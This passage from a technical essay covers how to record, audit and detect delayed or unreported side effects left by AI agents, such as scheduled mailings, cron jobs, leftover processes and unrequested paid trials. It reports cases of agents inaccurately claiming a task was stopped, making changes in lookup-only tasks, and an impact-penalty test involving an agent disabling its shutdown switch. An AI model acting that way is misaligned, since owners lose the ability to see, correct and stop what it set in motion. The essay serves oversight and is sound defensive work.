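Public reports of real incidents would probably overrepresent dramatic cases, because people can only report what they have noticed. Someone is likely to find an agent's leftover process if it crashes a server or produces a large bill, but a small monthly charge, or a script that uses little memory and never fails, could go unnoticed for years. The endless scripts in *Agents of Chaos* were discovered within a single conversation, but the person who had asked for them was trying to create a loop and knew what to look for.

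## How to record an effect that has not happened yet

The campaign agent logs the design tool's free trial in a line such as "15:10, subscription created, success". The line is true, but it does not include the $20 charge on 15 March.

More detail in the log would help only a little. If the agent also saved the text of the sign-up page, the log would contain the price, but under 1 March, so a search for payments due on 15 March would still find nothing. The log also would not show whether the owner had later cancelled the trial on the merchant's website, so a reader in April could not tell whether the shop was paying.

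A pending-effects record is the part of the agent's report that lists effects still to come. It has to hold future dates and stay correct as those dates pass. Researchers in databases and scientific computing worked on similar problems decades ago.

### When a fact holds and when someone recorded it

*A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985) argues that a database needs two times for each fact. Valid time is when the fact is true in the world, and transaction time is when the database stored it. The paper's examples of cases where the two differ include scheduled events that have not yet occurred and ones that should have occurred but did not.

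One example is a university's list of teaching staff. Merrie became a full professor on 1 December 1982, but the university didn't enter the promotion until 15 December, so anyone who looked up Merrie's rank on 10 December would have found "associate". On 1 December the university also recorded that Tom would be a full professor from 5 December. This was a mistake, and on 7 December someone corrected the rank to associate. A database that kept only the latest version would have no trace of the error, but one that stored both when a rank takes effect and when it was recorded can still show that Tom was listed as a full professor on 6 December.

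According to *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998), the system supplies transaction times and users usually supply valid times. Of the two, only valid times can extend into the future. The glossary calls a table with one valid time and one transaction time "bitemporal".

Suppose the design tool's merchant announces on 14 August that the price will rise to $25 from 15 September. A bitemporal record of the price would then have three rows.

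| Monthly price | Holds from | Holds until | Recorded on | Replaced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 15 March | no end known | 1 March | 14 August |
| $20 | 15 March | 15 September | 14 August | still current |
| $25 | 15 September | no end known | 14 August | still current |

The first row matters if the owner later disputes the agent's report. In October the price is $25, but the agent's March report gives $20, which looks like the agent's mistake. The first row shows that $20 was the right figure for October as far as anyone knew in March.

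With both times, a program can also reconstruct the list of pending effects for any past date. For an entry *e*, let *a* be the time someone recorded it, *b* the time a later version replaced it, and *v* the next firing. The list as it stood at time *r* is

$$P(r) = \{\, e : a_e \le r < b_e \ \text{ and } \ v_e > r \,\}$$

An entry that is still current after its *v* has passed needs checking, because the effect should have happened and nobody has recorded whether it did.

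### Plans and traces

The other useful distinction comes from research on provenance, the record of where data came from and how it was produced. In *Tracking Provenance in a Virtual Data Grid*, Clifford, Foster and colleagues (2007) describe a catalogue they built for scientific data, which stored two kinds of provenance. "Prospective provenance" was the recipe for a file, such as the program and its settings, and could exist before the file did. "Retrospective provenance" was the trace of each run, including the machine, the resources used and whether the program ended with an error.

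One of their test questions was to find every Monday run of a certain program with certain settings. The settings were in the recipe and the day was in the trace, so the answer required both. The shop could use the same method on its Monday summary. The plan lists runs on 2, 9, 16 and 23 March. If the trace has successful runs on the 2nd, 9th and 23rd, it shows no problem by itself, but comparing it with the plan reveals that the run on the 16th is missing.

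A recipe in this sense describes how to make a file on request, but it leaves out when anything will start, which the record of a pending effect needs to include.

PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, has the same gap by design. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) describes the world in terms of entities (things), activities (things that happen) and agents (whoever bears responsibility). The names of the relations between them, such as `wasGeneratedBy`, are deliberately in the past tense. *The Rationale of PROV* (Moreau, Groth and colleagues, 2015) explains that the standard is for describing past executions, not specifying future ones, which may never happen.

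The campaign agent could therefore use PROV on 1 March to record that it scheduled the email, that this created an entry in the mail provider's queue, and that it acted on the owner's behalf. It could not properly record the sending. An activity with a start time of 8 March would probably fit the format, but a reader would take it to mean the email had gone out.

PROV does allow a plan, which is an entity representing a set of steps that someone intends to carry out. Moreau and Missier suggest that people could use plans to check what happened against what someone intended, as with the missing summary. But the standard does not define what a plan contains. One agent could put the sending time in a field called "due" and another could put it in a sentence, and a program that reads both plans would not be able to determine when either email goes out.

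People can extend the PROV standard to record effects that have not happened yet. *The GDPR Provenance ontology* (ADAPT Centre, 2017) builds on PROV and an add-on for plans, and models how things should or will happen as well as what has happened. It covers consent and the handling of personal data, so it wouldn't describe a free trial without changes. But its structure would carry over well, with one entry for the plan and its trigger, and a linked entry for each time the trigger fires.

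### The fields and the reasons for them

A pending-effects record needs roughly the following fields.

| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Action that set it up | someone who finds the effect in June can look up why it exists |
| Scheduler | the owner has to go there to change or stop it |
| Identifier at the scheduler | there may be several similar items, and some services cannot cancel without it |
| Trigger, with time zone | "9:00" is a different moment in New York and London |
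| Repetition rule | a program can work out the later firings |
| End condition | the owner can see whether it will stop by itself |
| Account and payment method | it acts in someone's name or spends someone's money |
| Cost per firing and in total | $20 may seem too small to bother about, $200 may not |
| People affected | an error in a mailing reaches customers, an error in an export may reach nobody |
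| How to cancel, and until when | after that moment, the owner can only repair the damage |
| Responsible person | otherwise everyone may assume that someone else is watching |
| Evidence | a reader can judge how far to trust the entry |
| Date last checked | the entry may have been right only on that date |
| Status | the owner can tell what is still to come |

A scheduled job in Hermes already has about half of these fields. The example in Nous Research's documentation includes an identifier, the prompt, the schedule, the number of completed runs, the next run and where the result goes. It has no field for cost, the people affected or a responsible person, none of which the scheduler needs to run the job.

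The record should state the period that a total cost covers, because an effect with no end date has no final total. The design tool, for example, will cost $200 by 31 December or $240 in the first year.

iCalendar, the format in which calendar programs exchange events, has a precise notation for repetition called RRULE. The Monday summary would look like this:

`DTSTART;TZID=America/New_York:20260302T080000`

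`RRULE:FREQ=WEEKLY;BYDAY=MO`

The first line sets the first firing at 8:00 New York time on 2 March, and the second repeats it every Monday. Adding `;COUNT=10` would stop the summary after ten firings, and `;UNTIL=20260630T235959Z` would stop it at the end of June. A rule can't contain both. If it contains neither, the event repeats forever, which is easy to overlook because it isn't written anywhere in the line. The record therefore has a separate field for the end condition, where the agent has to write "none" if there isn't one.

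RRULE is precise, but schedulers don't necessarily follow it. iCalendar's rules skip a firing at a time that does not exist, such as 2:30 on 8 March, whereas Debian's version of cron runs the shop's export just after the clock change. Monthly payments can cause a bigger error. If a first payment falls on 31 March and the agent writes `FREQ=MONTHLY;BYMONTHDAY=31`, the rule gives six payments by the end of the year, because iCalendar skips months without a 31st. A billing system normally charges on the last day of a shorter month, which makes ten payments, so at $20 each the record would be $80 too low. Writing `BYMONTHDAY=-1`, for the last day of the month, fixes this case. It is still safer to copy the scheduler's own version of the schedule into the record too, and to trust that version if the two disagree.

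The record should include the name of the time zone as well as its offset from UTC. New York is five hours behind UTC on 1 March but four hours behind at 9:00 on 8 March. An agent that used the 1 March offset to schedule the email would set it for 14:00 UTC, and the customers would get it at 10:00. The record should also show where the zone comes from. In Hermes, a job uses the zone in the user's profile unless the job has its own. If the owner moved to Chicago and changed the profile, a summary without its own zone would arrive an hour later by New York time.

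It may be impossible to list in advance everyone a job will affect. A Hermes job can send its result to `all`, which Nous Research defines as the main channel of every chat service connected when the job runs. If the owner connects WhatsApp in July, a sales summary sent to `all` will then go there too. An accurate entry would be "every chat service connected when the job runs", followed by the services connected now.

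### What the user asked for, what the scheduler confirmed and what the agent inferred

These fields contain facts of uneven quality, and a reader can't tell them apart unless the record labels them.

| Item | The user requested | The scheduler confirmed | The agent inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | a mailing next Sunday at nine | a queued message, for release at 13:00 UTC on 8 March | 400 customers will receive it |
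| Design tool | a spring campaign | a 14-day trial | a $20 charge on 15 March |

If the request and the confirmation differ, the agent should correct the schedule before it finishes. It would miss the difference if it copied the requested time into its report without reading the scheduler's answer. The inferences are less certain. Some of the 400 addresses may no longer work, and the agent inferred the 15 March charge from "14 days free, then $20 a month" without being told of it by the merchant.

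Hermes makes a related distinction for messages it has sent. It records a delivery if a chat service reports success and returns a message identifier. Its connections to Slack, Matrix and Mattermost can report success without an identifier, in which case Hermes accepts the delivery but marks it "UNVERIFIED" in the list of jobs. It has a separate status for messages it has only queued.

When the sources disagree, the record should keep both versions. Moreau and colleagues allowed for several descriptions of the same events in PROV, even contradictory ones, because there may be no single authority on what happened. For example, the merchant's website might show "trial active" after the owner has received an email confirming the cancellation, and an agent that kept only one of these would remove the only sign that something is wrong.

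### The complete record for the spring campaign

The entries below describe the state at the end of the session on 1 March. They assume that the mail provider uses the JMAP standard, the public post is on Mastodon, and the Monday summary runs in Hermes. Values come from the scheduler's response or from the agent's log and settings, unless marked as inferences.

| Field | Email to customers | Public post |
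|---|---|---|
| Set up by | step 31 of the session, 14:05 | step 36, 14:20 |
| Scheduler | the mail provider | Mastodon |
| Identifier | submission `es-7041` | scheduled post `3221` |
| Trigger | 8 March 2026, 9:00 America/New_York (13:00 UTC) | 8 March 2026, noon America/New_York (16:00 UTC) |
| Repetition | none | none |
| End condition | ends after one sending | ends after one post |
| Account; payment method | shop@example.com; none | the shop's public account; none |
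| Cost | $0 | $0 |
| People affected | 400 customers on the list of 1 March (inferred) | anyone who can see the shop's posts (inferred) |
| How to cancel | cancel the submission before 9:00 on 8 March | delete the scheduled post before noon on 8 March |
| Responsible person | the owner | the owner |
| Evidence | the server's reply, with identifier and release time | the server's reply, with identifier and time |
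| Last checked | 1 March, 15:25 | 1 March, 15:25 |
| Status | pending | pending |

The two recurring items need more explanation in some fields.

| Field | Sales export | Monday summary |
|---|---|---|
| Set up by | step 44, 14:40 | step 52, 14:55 |
| Scheduler | cron on the shop's server | Hermes on the shop's server |
| Identifier | none; the line is `30 2 * * * /home/shop/export.sh` | job `a91c04e7b2d5` |
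| Trigger | 2 March 2026, 2:30, in the server's zone (America/New_York) | 2 March 2026, 8:00, in the job's own zone (America/New_York) |
| Repetition | `FREQ=DAILY`; on 8 March cron may run just after the clock change | `FREQ=WEEKLY;BYDAY=MO` |
| End condition | none | none |
| Account; payment method | server account `shop`; none | server account `shop`; the owner's account with the model provider |
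| Cost | $0 | about $0.50 a run and $22 by 31 December (inferred from one trial run) |
| People affected | the owner; the file contains customers' purchases | the owner, in a private chat; others depend on what the model does |
| How to cancel | delete the line, at any time | remove the job, at any time |
| Responsible person | the owner | the owner |
| Evidence | the crontab as it stood after the change | the Hermes job list |
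| Last checked | 1 March, 15:26 | 1 March, 15:26 |
| Status | pending | pending |

So much of the design tool's entry is inference that it needs a column for the basis of each value.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Set up by | step 58, 15:10, sign-up for a free trial | the agent's log |
| Scheduler | the merchant's billing system | inferred |
| Identifier | the account owner@example.com; no subscription number visible | the merchant's website |
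| Trigger | the end of the trial on 15 March 2026, unless someone cancels; hour and time zone unknown | inferred from the terms |
| Repetition | `FREQ=MONTHLY;BYMONTHDAY=15` | inferred from the terms |
| End condition | none | the merchant's terms |
| Account; payment method | the same account, which also receives notices; the owner's card ending 4417 | the sign-up form |
| Cost | $20 a payment; $200 by 31 December | price from the terms, total inferred |
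| People affected | the owner | inferred |
| How to cancel | on the merchant's billing page, by Friday 13 March | page checked; date chosen by the agent |
| Responsible person | the owner, who did not ask for this tool | the user's instruction |
| Evidence | a saved copy of the terms and the welcome email | the agent's files |
| Last checked | 1 March, 15:28 | the agent's log |
| Status | pending | the merchant's website |

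The cancellation date is Friday 13 March, which may seem earlier than necessary, because the agent doesn't know how the merchant counts the 14 days. If the merchant counts 14 periods of 24 hours from the sign-up at 15:10, the trial ends at 16:10 New York time on 15 March, because of the clock change. If it counts calendar days in UTC, the trial could end at 20:00 on 14 March, and a merchant in Asia might end it that morning. Cancelling on 13 March is safe in all these cases, and the owner loses at most two days of the trial.

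### What the entry for a scheduled prompt can contain

The owner can see from the export's entry what will happen each night. For the Monday summary, the agent can only list limits on the model's possible actions.

| Limit | Entry for the Monday summary |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "Summarise last week's sales and deal with anything unusual" |
| Model | whichever model the owner's settings select on the day |
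| Access | can read and change the sales database; can post in the owner's private chat |
| New scheduled jobs | not allowed |
| Running time | stops after ten minutes without activity; no overall limit |

Several of these depend on settings outside the job. In Hermes, a job uses its own model if it has one, otherwise the default for scheduled jobs, and if there is no default, the model the owner currently uses for chat. The agent can lock the job to the current model, but only when the user asks it to. Hermes also prevents scheduled runs from creating more scheduled jobs unless the owner has turned on `allow_agent_scheduling`. If the owner does this in May, the Monday summary could create jobs that the March entry does not mention, and Hermes would list them among all the others without marking where they came from.

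The ten-minute limit applies only to inactivity, though it is easy to misreport as the maximum running time. According to Nous Research, a run can continue for hours if the model keeps using tools. The $0.50 estimate therefore comes with no upper limit on the cost.

An owner who reads such an entry should probably consider the worst that the listed access allows. With the access above, the model could alter the sales data, for example if it treated a renamed column as a mistake. If the agent had also connected the shop's email account, the field for people affected would have to include every customer, even though the prompt asks only for a summary.

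### A short version for the user

Few owners will read 14 fields for each of five items. The full record can go in a file, with a short version in the final message:

> I started a free trial of a design tool. Unless you cancel on the tool's billing page by **Friday 13 March**, it will charge $20 to your card ending 4417 on 15 March and every month after that ($200 by the end of the year). You can change the email to 400 customers until **9:00 on Sunday 8 March** and the public post until **noon that day**. A sales export will run every night at 2:30, and an AI summary that can also change your sales data will run every Monday at 8:00. Both start tomorrow and have no end date. You can stop them using the file `pending-effects`.

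The trial is listed first, even though the email has the earliest date, because the trial is the only item that the owner did not ask for and that costs money if the owner does nothing. An agent could reasonably order the items differently, as long as those with deadlines come before those without.

### Statuses and the moves between them

The record becomes misleading if nobody updates it after 1 March. Six statuses are enough for most effects.

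| Status | Meaning | Can change to |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | the effect has not fired and still can | any other status |
| Fired | there is evidence that the effect took place | none |
| Cancelled | the scheduler confirmed before the firing that it will not happen | none |
| Expired | the chance to fire has passed, and the scheduler did not try | none |
| Failed | the scheduler tried, and there is evidence that the effect did not happen | none |
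| Unknown | the effect may or may not have happened, or a cancellation may or may not have worked | any other status, once there is evidence |

For a recurring effect, the rule and each firing have separate statuses. If the export fails on 5 March, that firing is "failed" while the rule stays "pending", because cron will run it again the next night. When a scheduler retries a failed payment, the retry gets its own entry, linked to the first, so that a later success doesn't hide the failure.

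An effect's status should not change from "pending" to "fired" just because its scheduled time has passed. The agents in Vending-Bench made this mistake when they treated an order as delivered because its delivery date had come. A campaign email scheduled for 9:00 on 8 March may still be in the queue at 9:01. If nobody can find out whether it was sent, its status becomes "unknown".

Hermes shows how a scheduler can decide that it does not know. It records each attempt to run a job as claimed, then running, and finally as completed, failed or unknown. If the machine restarts during a run, Hermes checks whether the program that was doing the work still exists. It marks the attempt as unknown only if that program has gone, or has been silent for longer than the greatest of three times the inactivity limit, the time limit for scripts and two hours. With the default settings, this is

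$$\max(3 \times 10\ \text{min},\ 60\ \text{min},\ 120\ \text{min}) = 120\ \text{min}$$

Hermes never automatically repeats an attempt marked unknown, because it may have taken effect. Its delivery queue also marks an interrupted message as unknown.

The distinction is less clear in the part of Hermes that users see. The job's own status changes to `delivery_failed`, with a note that the outcome is unknown. A person who reads the note will check the chat before resending the message, but a program that reads only the status might resend it right away, and the recipient could get it twice. A pending-effects record should therefore keep "unknown" as the status.

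Cancelling can be ambiguous too. Hermes lists a run as cancelled when a user stops it partway, but stopping it doesn't undo anything the run has done. If the Monday summary had posted a message before the owner stopped it, that firing should be recorded as "fired", with a note that the run did not finish. A subscription that the owner has set to end on 15 May should stay "pending" until then, with that date as its end condition, because someone could still reverse the cancellation.

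A final status can also turn out to be wrong. The mail provider might report on 8 March that the email was sent, and the owner might learn two days later that it never left the server. The agent should then add a corrected entry, dated 10 March, and keep the old one, because the owner may need to know what the record showed between those dates.

### How public accounts treat money that is committed but not yet paid

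Governments have a similar problem with their budgets. If a town counted only payments, then ordered a fire engine in June and paid for it in December, the money would seem to be available until December, and the town could spend it twice.

US federal agencies avoid this by recording an "obligation" when they enter into a binding agreement and an "outlay" when they pay. The law requires written evidence of the agreement before an agency can record an obligation. When an agency cancels an order, or the final price is lower than expected, it releases the unused money and can use it for something else, within limits. A pending-effects record also starts before the payment, depends on evidence and needs an update when plans change.

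The comparison does not hold for the free trial, because on 1 March the owner can still cancel at no cost, so the shop has no obligation to pay. An accountant who recorded only binding commitments would correctly enter $0, but that is little help to an owner who is about to forget the trial. The shop needs another column for money that will leave the account if nobody acts. With a software budget of $300 for the year and a cancellation on 20 April, the figures would be as follows.

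| Date | Paid | Already owed | Due by 31 December if nobody acts | Left in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | $0 | $0 | $200 | $100 |
| 16 March | $20 | $0 | $180 | $100 |
| 21 April | $40 | $0 | $0 | $260 |

The amount left is the budget minus the other three columns. It does not change when the first payment goes through, because the shop had already allowed for that payment. If the shop had instead signed a contract for a full year, paid at $16 a month, it would owe the remaining $176 after the first payment even if the owner stopped using the tool, so all $176 would belong under "already owed".

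### How long to keep the record

Suppose the agent had chosen the $192 annual plan. The first payment would be on 15 March 2026 and the next on 15 March 2027, more than a year after the session. If the agent's log no longer existed by then, the owner would see a $192 charge and have no way to find out why.

The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, if the logs are under their control and no other law sets a different period. Providers must also keep technical documents for ten years, but these describe the system, not its individual runs. A log deleted after exactly six months would be gone on 1 September 2026, over half a year before the renewal.

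These duties do not yet apply. The EU changed the timetable in 2026, and the Council gave final approval in late June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules for the main list of high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect.

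Even then, the rules would probably not cover the campaign agent. The list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and a marketing campaign for a small shop in New York is very different from these. The shop therefore has to choose its own period.

A fixed number of months is a poor choice, because it takes no account of what is still pending. It would be better to keep each entry until its last possible firing, *t*, plus the time *d* in which someone might dispute or need to explain it:

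$$K = t + d$$

Card disputes are often possible for about 120 days, so if the owner cancels the annual plan after the renewal in March 2027, the entry should stay until at least 13 July 2027. Tax rules may require the shop to keep the receipt for several years, and the entry could be kept with it. An effect with no end has no last firing, so its entry should stay for as long as the effect does. Hermes follows part of this rule in its own history. It limits the number of finished runs it keeps but never deletes an active one.

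Deleting history too early can also make an effect happen twice. If a user restores an old copy of Hermes' job file from a backup, a job that has already run may appear to be due again. Hermes skips the repeat if its history shows a completed run with the same scheduled time, but it can't do this if it has already deleted that record. The history should also not be in the same backup as the jobs, because restoring both would remove the record that a job had run.

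Some details should be deleted sooner. The email's entry needs the number of recipients and the name of the list, but not the 400 addresses, which the mail provider already has. The results of scheduled prompts can disappear too soon, because Hermes deletes a job's saved results along with the job. A job can also remove itself once it has found what it was set up to find, and the result of its last run then exists only in the message it sent. If the shop wants to keep that result, it has to store a copy elsewhere before the job ends.

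## How to find pending effects the agent did not report

The record for the spring campaign contains only what the agent put into it. If the agent forgot about a script it left running at 14:33, an owner who checks every entry will still miss the script. To find such effects, someone has to look wherever effects can be pending, without relying on the agent's report.

### Comparing schedulers before and after the session

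A small program can do most of this. Before the session, it lists everything waiting in every scheduler the agent could reach. When the session ends, it makes the same lists again and subtracts. If *B* is the set of items before and *A* the set after, the new items are

$$N = A \setminus B$$

The program then tries to match each new item to an action in the agent's log. An item that matches an action but is missing from the record is an unreported effect. If an item matches no action, the program marks it as unexplained, and a person has to find out where it came from.

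Subtracting the other way as well shows what disappeared during the session. An agent that tidied up the crontab might have deleted the line that backs up the shop's database every night, and a record of pending effects would not show that the backups had stopped.

| Where effects wait | How to list them |
|---|---|
| cron | `crontab -l` for each account; the files `/etc/crontab`, `/etc/cron.d/*` and `/etc/cron.daily/*` (also `hourly`, `weekly`, `monthly`) |
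| at | `atq`, then `at -c` with the job number to see the command |
| systemd | `systemctl list-timers --all`, and again with `--user` for each account |
| Running processes | `ps -eo pid,ppid,user,lstart,args` |
| Cloud jobs | for example `gcloud scheduler jobs list` or `aws scheduler list-schedules`, in every region |
| Scheduled prompts | the job lists in Hermes, OpenClaw, Claude or ChatGPT |
| Queued email | in JMAP, `EmailSubmission/query` with `after` set to the current time |
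| Queued posts and chat messages | Slack's list for each access token; Mastodon's scheduled posts; WordPress posts with status "future" |
| Subscriptions and bank payments | each merchant's billing page; the bank's lists of standing orders and direct debits |

Finding all cron jobs takes several lookups because `crontab -l` shows only one account's jobs. According to *cron(8)*, the directory `/etc/cron.d` lets software packages add their own jobs, so an agent can create a scheduled job just by installing a package. Debian also runs the scripts in `/etc/cron.daily`, but it ignores any file with a dot in its name. If the agent put `export.sh` there, the comparison would show a new daily job that never runs.

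The program only needs to compare each scheduled item's identifier, schedule, content and account, and should not compare the raw output of these commands. The systemd list shows the time left until each timer fires, so its lines change even if nobody touches a timer. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of training environments for agents that operate computers, deals with the same problem by ignoring fields that change by themselves, such as the time someone last viewed an item.

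Suppose the comparison for the campaign finds seven new items.

| New item | Matching action | In the record? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email `es-7041` | step 31 | yes | reported |
| Public post `3221` | step 36 | yes | reported |
| Sales export in cron | step 44 | yes | reported |
| Monday summary in Hermes | step 52 | yes | reported |
| Endless loop that resizes photos, started at 14:33 | step 41 | no | unreported |
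| New file in `/etc/cron.d`, dated 14:31 | step 40, installing an image tool | no | unreported |
| New line in a developer's crontab | none | no | unexplained |

The sixth item is the hardest to match. The agent's log doesn't mention cron at 14:31, and only the time connects the file to the installation. Comparing after every command would make the connection clearer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) does this for files, with a file system that shows the agent a summary of all changes after each command. In 11 test tasks, a routine command, such as one that cleans up build files, also did hidden damage, for example by deleting source code. No agent reliably prevented the damage without the summary, but an agent that had it could notice the damage and restore an earlier version. The same approach would catch a new file in `/etc/cron.d` if it covered that directory, but not an email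 in a provider's queue.

Finding pending effects requires checking the schedulers, even after reading the agent's log. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent working in a terminal made changes in 9 of 465 tasks that asked it only to look something up, and an agent with a fixed set of tools did so in 2 of 466. These counts come from what the agents sent and what the platform returned, so they leave out anything the platform then did on its own. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) instead compares the final database with an expected one in 507 business tasks, which also catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. The shop doesn't have a correct final state written down in advance, as a test can, so it needs the list from before the session.

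### Why the agent's own task list is not enough

Coding agents keep lists of the background tasks they start, but these lists can omit tasks that are still running. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested how well three agents list and stop such tasks, with five runs for each. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task and removed the task from its table, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI listed its background processes but had no tool to stop them, and the identifiers it listed belonged to a wrapper around the process, not the process itself. Codex CLI stopped its task correctly. Each agent's results were the same in all five runs, but five runs cannot rule out occasional exceptions, and the results apply only to the versions tested.

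The parent of the surviving process in Claude Code had also exited. Linux normally reassigns such a process to `init`, the first process on the machine, so a search for everything under the agent's own process would miss it. Searching by account and start time works better. Another option is to start the agent in its own control group with `systemd-run --scope`, because the processes it launches normally stay in that group after their parent exits. Jobs that cron starts later are outside the group, so the comparison still has to include the crontabs.

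A listed item may also never fire. In the same tests, a scheduled task that Claude Code had restored with its session did not fire while the program ran without its interactive interface.

### What the comparison misses

The comparison covers only the schedulers that someone thought to include, and there are more schedulers than most owners would expect. A database can run its own scheduled commands, a spreadsheet can run a script every morning, and a file in a GitHub project can start a weekly job on GitHub's computers. Other effects are triggered by events instead of a schedule. A line in the shell's start-up file runs when someone next opens a terminal, and a mail filter forwards every message that matches it. In ServiceNow, which companies use to handle internal requests, the tool-using agent in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* most often changed things by creating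 "script includes". This stored code runs with the privileges of the agent's login when another part of the system calls it.

A job can also change while its entry in the scheduler stays the same. Suppose the shop's crontab already had a line that runs `backup.sh` at 4:00 every night, and the agent edited that script to also delete old photos. The crontab is identical before and after, so the subtraction shows no difference. To catch this, the program has to compare the before and after contents of every script a job runs, and of any scripts those scripts run. For a scheduled prompt, it has to compare the prompt and any instruction files the job loads.

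The free trial is missing from the seven items because card networks do not offer customers a complete list of the merchants that have saved their card, and a bank statement shows a subscription only after the first payment. The owner can only look for traces. The agent's log should show every form in which it entered the card number, and each of those merchants has a billing page to check. The merchant's welcome email may contain the terms. Some merchants also test a new card with a small temporary charge, which can appear in the bank's app the same day. The search is easier if a separate program fills in the card number for the agent, because that program can keep its own list of where it did so.

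A welcome email, or a cloud job that takes a few minutes to set up, can appear after the session ends. A second list made half an hour later would catch these, but it would also include more changes by other people.

On a busy server, changes the agent did not make could outnumber the ones it did. Making the same comparison over a period when no agent is running can show roughly how many to expect. If an ordinary afternoon produces three new items, three unexplained items after a session are not especially suspicious. They could still be the agent's, so the count does not replace looking at each one.

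### Comparing two futures

The quiet afternoon shows roughly what would have changed without the agent. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, developed a more exact version of this idea to penalise side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward based on how far the current state is from a baseline state, and they consider three baselines.

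The simplest baseline is the starting state, which the comparison of schedulers also uses. This baseline attributes every change to the agent, including changes made by others. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. An agent that lost reward for any difference from the starting state took the dish off the belt, because the customer's meal would have counted as a change.

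Another baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing from the start. This baseline gives the agent no reason to interfere with the customer, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. If the task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off a belt, the vase would have broken without the agent. After collecting its reward, the agent therefore has a reason to put the vase back on the belt so that the world matches the baseline again.

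*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that avoids both problems, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it in a revision of their paper. This method compares the state after each action with the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing at that step only. The agent is then penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. Later work such as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline.

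The comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole immediately afterwards, so the comparison finds no harm. At the next step, the vase is already on the belt in both versions of the world and will break in both if the agent does nothing, so the agent is never penalized for the broken vase.

Inaction rollouts reveal pending effects by simulating what happens from a given state if the agent does nothing more. The method runs one rollout from the state after the action and another from the state that would have existed without it. The vase falls and breaks only in the first rollout.

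To turn this into a number, let *V* measure how good a state is. Let $s_0$ be the state to evaluate, and let $s_k$ be the state *k* steps later if the agent does nothing. The rollout value is

$$RV(s_0) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V(s_k)$$

The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Multiplying by 1 − *γ* makes the weights add up to 1, so the rollout value is a weighted average over the whole future. The effect of the action is the rollout value without it minus the rollout value with it. Krakovna and colleagues also give a step-by-step formula for the rollout value, but it does not match the sum. A version that matches is $RV(s_0) = (1-\gamma)V(s_0) + \gamma\,RV(s_1)$.

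Let *V* be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. If the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the values of *V* are 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, and the rollout value is (1 − *γ*)(1 + *γ*), or 1 − *γ*². Without the action, the rollout value is 1. The difference is *γ*², which is 0.81 for a discount factor of 0.9, whereas the comparison without rollouts gave 0.

In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, looking only one step ahead failed. The agent would be shut down unless it disabled a switch within two steps, and it was supposed to leave the switch alone. Disabling the switch at the first step seemed to change very little, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable it at the next. The penalty before scaling was 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would have given 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. The same mistake is easy to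 make with the free trial. The owner can still cancel on any day before 15 March, so another day of doing nothing seems to have no effect.

### The free trial run forward

For the design tool, each step of the method is one day, and *V* is the balance of the shop's bank account. Day 0 is 1 March 2026. In one future the agent started the trial, and in the other it did not. Nobody cancels the trial, and everything else is the same in both futures.

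| Day of the comparison | Date | Difference between the two balances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March 2026 | $0 |
| 10 | 11 March 2026 | $0 |
| 14 | 15 March 2026, after the charge | $20 |
| 60 | 30 April 2026 | $40 |
| 365 | 1 March 2027 | $240 |

The result depends almost entirely on the horizon, which is how far ahead the futures are compared. Turner and colleagues compared them at step 9, which was reasonable in a simulation that lasted at most 20 steps. With steps of one day, the same comparison would end on 10 March and find nothing. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, also notes that the horizon has to be long enough to include an action's delayed effects.

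Even a year can be too short. With the annual plan, a comparison on 1 March 2027 would miss the renewal two weeks later. A horizon that includes at least the second occurrence of every recurring effect would avoid this, but only for effects someone already knows about.

The rollout value has no fixed horizon, since it adds up the whole future with decreasing weights. A $20 payment on day *t* lowers the balance on that day and every day after it, so it adds

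$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^k \times 20 = 20\,\gamma^t$$

to the difference. The payments fall on days 14, 45, 75 and so on. Adding them up gives very different answers for different discount factors.

| Discount factor per day | How far ahead the average weight falls | Difference in rollout value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 days | about $5 |
| 0.99 | 99 days | about $66 |
| 0.999 | 999 days | about $657 |

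With a discount factor of 0.9, most of the weight falls before the trial ends, so the trial looks almost free. With 0.999, the difference is larger than $240 because the plan has no end date, so the sum includes payments in later years.

None of these figures is the price of the trial. Discounting is useful for training an agent because training requires a single finite number even when an effect never ends. An owner would learn more from an undiscounted total with an end date, such as "$240 by 1 March 2027".

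The choice of *V* matters too. If *V* measures only the bank balance, a mailing with the wrong price to 400 customers has no effect on the day it goes out. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized according to the weight of the plant's waste. The controller might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. For the campaign, it would be better to list the differences in money, messages, files and access separately than to combine them in one score.

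### What the agent or the owner might still do

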